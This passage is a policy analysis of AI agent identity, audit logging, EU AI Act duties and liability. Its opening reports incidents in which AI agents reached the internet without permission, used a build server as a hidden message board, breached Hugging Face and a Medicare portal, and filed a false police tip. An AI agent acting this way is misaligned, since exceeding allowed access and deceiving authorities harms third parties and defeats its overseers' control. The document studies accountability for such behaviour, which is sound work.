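OpenAI had earlier opportunities to notice the danger. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert correctly traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym and noticed that they were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the activity was. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face,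 but it made that estimate by applying the monitoring to an attack it already understood.

### Two longer delays

Hugging Face learned who its attacker was a week after the attack ended, but others waited longer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

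In July, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) cover the case. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

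In cases like these, the operator may be the only party with a transcript that connects the action to an agent. A tip sent through a website can look the same whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the police, unlike Hugging Face, had no second investigation to compare it with. The Philadelphia tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. A detective who believed it could have spent two months on a false lead before learning that an AI agent had written it.

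## Legal duties, agent registries and privacy

Investigators of the 2026 incidents relied mainly on transcripts that the operators had kept. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require some companies to keep similar logs, but that requirement does not apply yet. The Act does not require agents to identify themselves to other agents.

### Logging duties in the EU

The Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Many of these have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Others belong to regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep these logs for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets out. The European Commission's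 *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the deployer, the company that uses the system. Each company must keep only the logs under its control.

The rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
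|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Article 19) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
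| Keep logs for at least six months and assign human oversight (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list, so the invoice company would probably have no duty under the three logging articles even in 2028. If it used five agents to sort job applications instead, it would have to keep logs from December 2027, unless the system was already in use by then. The Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

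A log that complies with the Act may still not identify the agent that acted. Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring a system after its sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they don't have to record an agent or its role.

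*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share a task, because many failures come from unclear roles and delegation. It proposes that logs also record each transfer of authority, the role a system declared, the role it actually played, and who owned the final decision. The text of Article 12 gives this argument some support, since it asks for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". If five agents share a hiring decision, it is hard to see how a log could be appropriate without telling the agents apart. But this is one reading of the Act, and the guidelines the Commission must issue on these articles could adopt a weaker one.

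Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, so a Reviewer agent could not fill that role. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough evidence. A company should be able to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what should have triggered an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

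Keeping logs for six months would have covered the delays in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases. But if a claimant sues after a year, a company may have lawfully deleted its logs. Each company also has to keep only the logs it controls, so two companies can both comply and still be unable to join their records.

### Disclosure to people, not to agents

The postponement did not change the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the transparency rules, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the rule for systems that interact directly with people was not deferred. If Payer emails the supplier's accountant, its provider must therefore have designed it so that the accountant learns that the sender is an AI system.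 The duty doesn't apply if the supplier's own agent reads the email. An agent often can't tell whether a person or another agent will read its message, so the simplest way to comply is to disclose every time.

The accountant learns only that an AI system wrote the email, not which system or on whose behalf. The marks that providers must put in AI-generated text have the same limit, unlike the provenance signals that give each agent its own key.

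No general law elsewhere appears to require agents to identify themselves to one another, though rules for particular industries can come close. For example, EU payment law generally requires a bank to authenticate the customer behind an electronic payment. For the €4,800 transfer, that customer is the invoice company, so the bank can identify the account holder without knowing which agent used the account.

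### What official frameworks ask an operator to show

The US, Australian and Singaporean governments have published or commissioned work on agents, none of it binding.

In the US, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity as a core research priority. Its concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions about which facts an agent's identity should include, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and how to log an agent's intent as well as its actions. The proposed project would also track where prompts and data came from. If NIST turned these questions into guidance, the invoice company would need to show that an agent rather than a person sent the €4,800, which user had delegated the authority, and that the account number came from the forged invoice.

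The project initially covers only agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would therefore help the company with its own five agents more than it would help a bank approached by an unknown one. Comments on the paper closed in April, but in mid-November the NIST centre in charge, NCCoE, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre had by then released a summary of the responses. NIST has also started a blog series on the subject, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

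The Australian framework covers dealings between companies in more detail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, for the industry department, but this does not commit the government to following it. The framework distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents interact in the open with no common authority.

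In the shared setting, they warn of a "broken attribution chain", in which every company has logs but nobody can join them. To prevent this, each participant should be able to show three things:

- a principal behind each of its agents that the others can verify;
- entries in a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed;
- a signed record of what its own agents did.

The signature commits the participant to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true.

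Companies also have to agree on what their records mean. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee that lists the quantity as 18 and the date as 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Their logs would match exactly, but the companies would disagree about what the buyer had authorised.

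An agent's authority can also change during a task. In one example, a purchasing agent checks its $20,000 limit once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. During the negotiation, its principal lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes a deal above that. To resolve a dispute over the deal, the buyer would have to show which limit applied when the agent committed to it, not just when the negotiation started. Reid and colleagues suggest a final confirmation before the deal and a period in which the principal can withdraw.

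The framework recommends treating every counterparty in the open setting as untrusted. Operators can still give their own agents verifiable credentials, but these help only with counterparties that use the same standards.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Anita Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It is voluntary and asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment and to keep people accountable for what it does. To follow it, the invoice company would need to be able to show what limits it had placed on Payer and who was answerable for them.

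### When several companies' agents cause one loss

Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice case comes from Company A. While working, it selects a matching agent from Company B and a reviewing agent from Company C, and no person approves the choice. Both agents fail in their checks. Srinivasan explains why three established legal doctrines fit this case badly:

- *Component parts.* Product liability law distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. A's software did the assembling, but A never chose the parts.
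- *Employer's liability.* An employer answers for what employees do in their jobs. The finance officer gave the orchestrator a task but may not know that B's and C's agents exist.
- *Joint wrongdoing.* Several parties can share liability for one harm, but the claimant has to show what each contributed, and few systems record enough for that.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. None of the three companies could therefore use its own agent's autonomy as a defence, but each could still argue that another company's agent caused the loss.

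Srinivasan proposes that legislators choose a rule for such cases in advance, and lists the first three options in the table. The fourth comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a report on a workshop. Participants favoured assigning responsibility beforehand, for instance through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The table assumes that a court with good logs would find B and C equally at fault.

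| Rule | If the logs show which agents failed | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | B and C each owe the full €4,800, but the invoice company can collect it only once | The invoice company may be unable to show that either contributed, and recovers nothing |
| Proportional fault | B and C owe €2,400 each | The court has no basis for dividing the loss |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | A can escape by showing that B's and C's agents failed | A owes €4,800 |
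| Strict liability for a party named in advance | That party owes €4,800 and can try to recover it from B and C | That party owes €4,800 and probably can't pass it on |

Under the first two rules, missing logs protect the vendors, so B and C have little reason to keep good ones. Under the last two, missing logs hurt whoever has to pay, and A would have a strong reason to use only agents that keep records. That seems a better incentive, although A might also refuse to work with small vendors. Contracts between the companies would settle part of the question, and many limit what a vendor owes.

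The EU has partly addressed the problem of missing evidence in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help the invoice company.

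California's case against OpenAI starts from a stronger position. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had acknowledged in July that the agents were its own, and a claim about its safeguards doesn't depend on which of about 700 agents did what. But if OpenAI and Hugging Face had never shared their findings with each other, the state might not have known whom to sue.

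### IDs, liability or checks on actions

Policymakers could require every agent to have an ID, hold the operator liable no matter which of its agents acted, or check only actions with serious consequences.

Mandatory IDs would help most when dealing with strangers. Reid and colleagues note that without them, an agent can cheat one partner and approach the next under a new name. With a lasting ID, a bank could warn other banks about an agent, and a victim could find its operator. But people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious issuer for an ID, and a thief would have no reason to ask for one. The rule would work only if services turned away agents without IDs. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that services may be unable to do this because an agent in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer.

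If the operator is liable, a victim does not have to work out which agent acted. A British Columbia tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. An operator that always pays also has a reason to supervise its agents and keep good records. However, the victim still has to find the operator, which took Hugging Face a week, and the operator may be unable to pay or may itself have been deceived.

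A liability law could make IDs compulsory in practice even if it never mentions them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, platforms that bear liability will restrict what agents can do and require strict identification and monitoring.

Checks on actions work even when an agent doesn't reveal itself. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a receipt, a way to undo the result, and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible. A service would apply these to everyone, so it wouldn't need to know whether a person or an agent was in control. Loosemore does not know whether methods developed for payments will also work for benefits, health or housing.

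Banks already carry out one such check. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and to warn the customer if they don't match. The forged invoice would trigger this warning, but it would go to Payer, which might proceed anyway, so the company would have to make sure that the warning reached a person. It is harder to decide in advance which other actions to check. The tip to the Philadelphia police was sent through an ordinary web form, and each vote in a Sybil attack looks harmless.

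A well-placed check would have prevented the €4,800 loss, and liability would determine who had to cover it. A universal ID would add little, because everyone already knows whose agents were involved. It would matter more when agents from unknown operators interact, but even then a service could ask for a verified operator only before a consequential transaction. Loosemore's proposal similarly combines checks on actions with verification of whatever credentials an agent presents. This selective approach would leave many minor abuses untraceable but expose far fewer people to tracking.

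### What a stable ID reveals about its user

Suppose a personal agent uses the same ID to order medicine, search for cheap flats and apply for jobs. The pharmacy, the landlord and the recruiter each see only their own dealings with the agent. Anyone who obtained all three logs could join them by the ID and learn that one person was ill, short of money and looking for work. If one log also contained a delivery address, that address would identify the person in the other two.

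Browser tracking already allows something similar, but Flanagan points out that agents may reveal more. A browser's history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could show that they needed a flight under a certain price that suited their medical condition, to attend a job interview their employer didn't know about. Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that connect a person's activities across different services.

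A service often doesn't need to know who the user is. To accept a booking, an airline needs to know that the agent is authorized to spend the money, and a credential can prove this without naming the person. An ID shared by all of an operator's agents, like the single address Google uses for its signed requests, also reveals little about any one user. But anyone harmed by an agent must then ask the operator which agent and user were involved. A fresh ID for each instance is a useful compromise. A bank would see "payer/80412" only once, and only the operator's log would connect it to earlier instances.

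Audit logs also create a privacy problem. The records in the invoice case name the finance officer as principal, and a customer-service agent's log may contain whole conversations. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 is subject to that law. Deleting a record from a hash chain would normally prevent an auditor from recomputing the chain. A company can avoid this by storing the personal details separately and putting only their hash in the chain. It should add a random number to the details before hashing them, because someone could otherwise guess a name and check whether the hash matched. The company can then delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain.

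### Pseudonyms that an authority can open

A pseudonym can hide the user from ordinary services and still allow an investigator to find them. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced an early version of the idea, the group signature, in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message, outsiders can confirm only that some member signed it, and a designated party can find out who. A version for personal agents could work like this:

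1. An issuer checks the user's identity once and certifies a secret number that stays in the user's software.
2. For each service, the software computes a pseudonym from the secret and the service's name.
3. It proves to the service that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret, without revealing the secret. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. It attaches the user's name in encrypted form, which only an opening authority can read, and proves in the same way that this is the name the issuer checked.
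5. If the agent causes harm, the service sends the encrypted name to the authority, which decides whether there are grounds to open it.

In simplified form, with H as a hash function, step 2 is

```
pseudonym = H(secret, service name)
```

A user always has the same pseudonym at the pharmacy, so the pharmacy can recognise a returning customer or block an abusive one. The landlord sees a different pseudonym for that user, and the pharmacy and landlord can't match the two. This would also limit Sybil attacks, because a thief's six agents would share one pseudonym at the invoice company and could cast only one vote there, if the issuer had let the thief register only once.

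The main risk is that the opening authority could expose every user. Secret misuse is harder if the authority's key is split among, say, a court, a regulator and a data protection body, so that at least two of them must cooperate to use it. The split gives little protection where the government controls all three.

Pseudonyms also don't hide the other data an agent sends. A card number, internet address, delivery address or the agent's own messages can link two pseudonyms. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which agents told to keep information private routinely disclosed it while trying to be helpful, for instance when explaining why a time didn't suit. Opening a pseudonym also identifies only the registered user, who may not be the person responsible.

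### Who would run a registry

No organisation is the obvious choice to run a registry for all agents. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents but acknowledged that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A national registry would also cover only agents whose operators were within that country's reach.

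Companies that host agents can issue IDs to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues see no incentive for them to issue IDs to agents they don't control. Payment networks could instead identify agents that make purchases. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) also lists GLEIF, a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, among the organisations building ways to verify agents. GLEIF could help identify the invoice company, but most people who use a personal agent have no company to register.

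Reid and colleagues compare the missing institution to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues certificates for websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. A registry could do that for agents just as cheaply, but it would have to examine documents to find out which person or company is responsible. On the forum Moltbook, researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents, so registering the people would require far fewer checks than registering each agent.

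Once services require registration, whoever runs the registry can shut people out. People without official documents might be unable to register, and the fees and paperwork might deter hobbyists and small developers. Services could also use registration to protect their profits. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some business models if it compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement. A shop could exclude such agents by accepting only registrations from its partners.

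A registry that can cancel an ID has even more power. It needs to act quickly against a stolen credential, but if it cancelled Payer's ID by mistake, the invoice company could not pay its suppliers until someone corrected the error. Operators would need to know why their agent's ID was cancelled and have a fast way to appeal.

Flanagan also mentions people who need an agent's help to use websites because of a disability. If such a person runs an unregistered agent at home, a rule against unregistered agents would bar them from services that others can use. Services could reduce this harm by letting any agent read pages and fill in forms, and asking for proof of authority only when it tries to do something with serious consequences.
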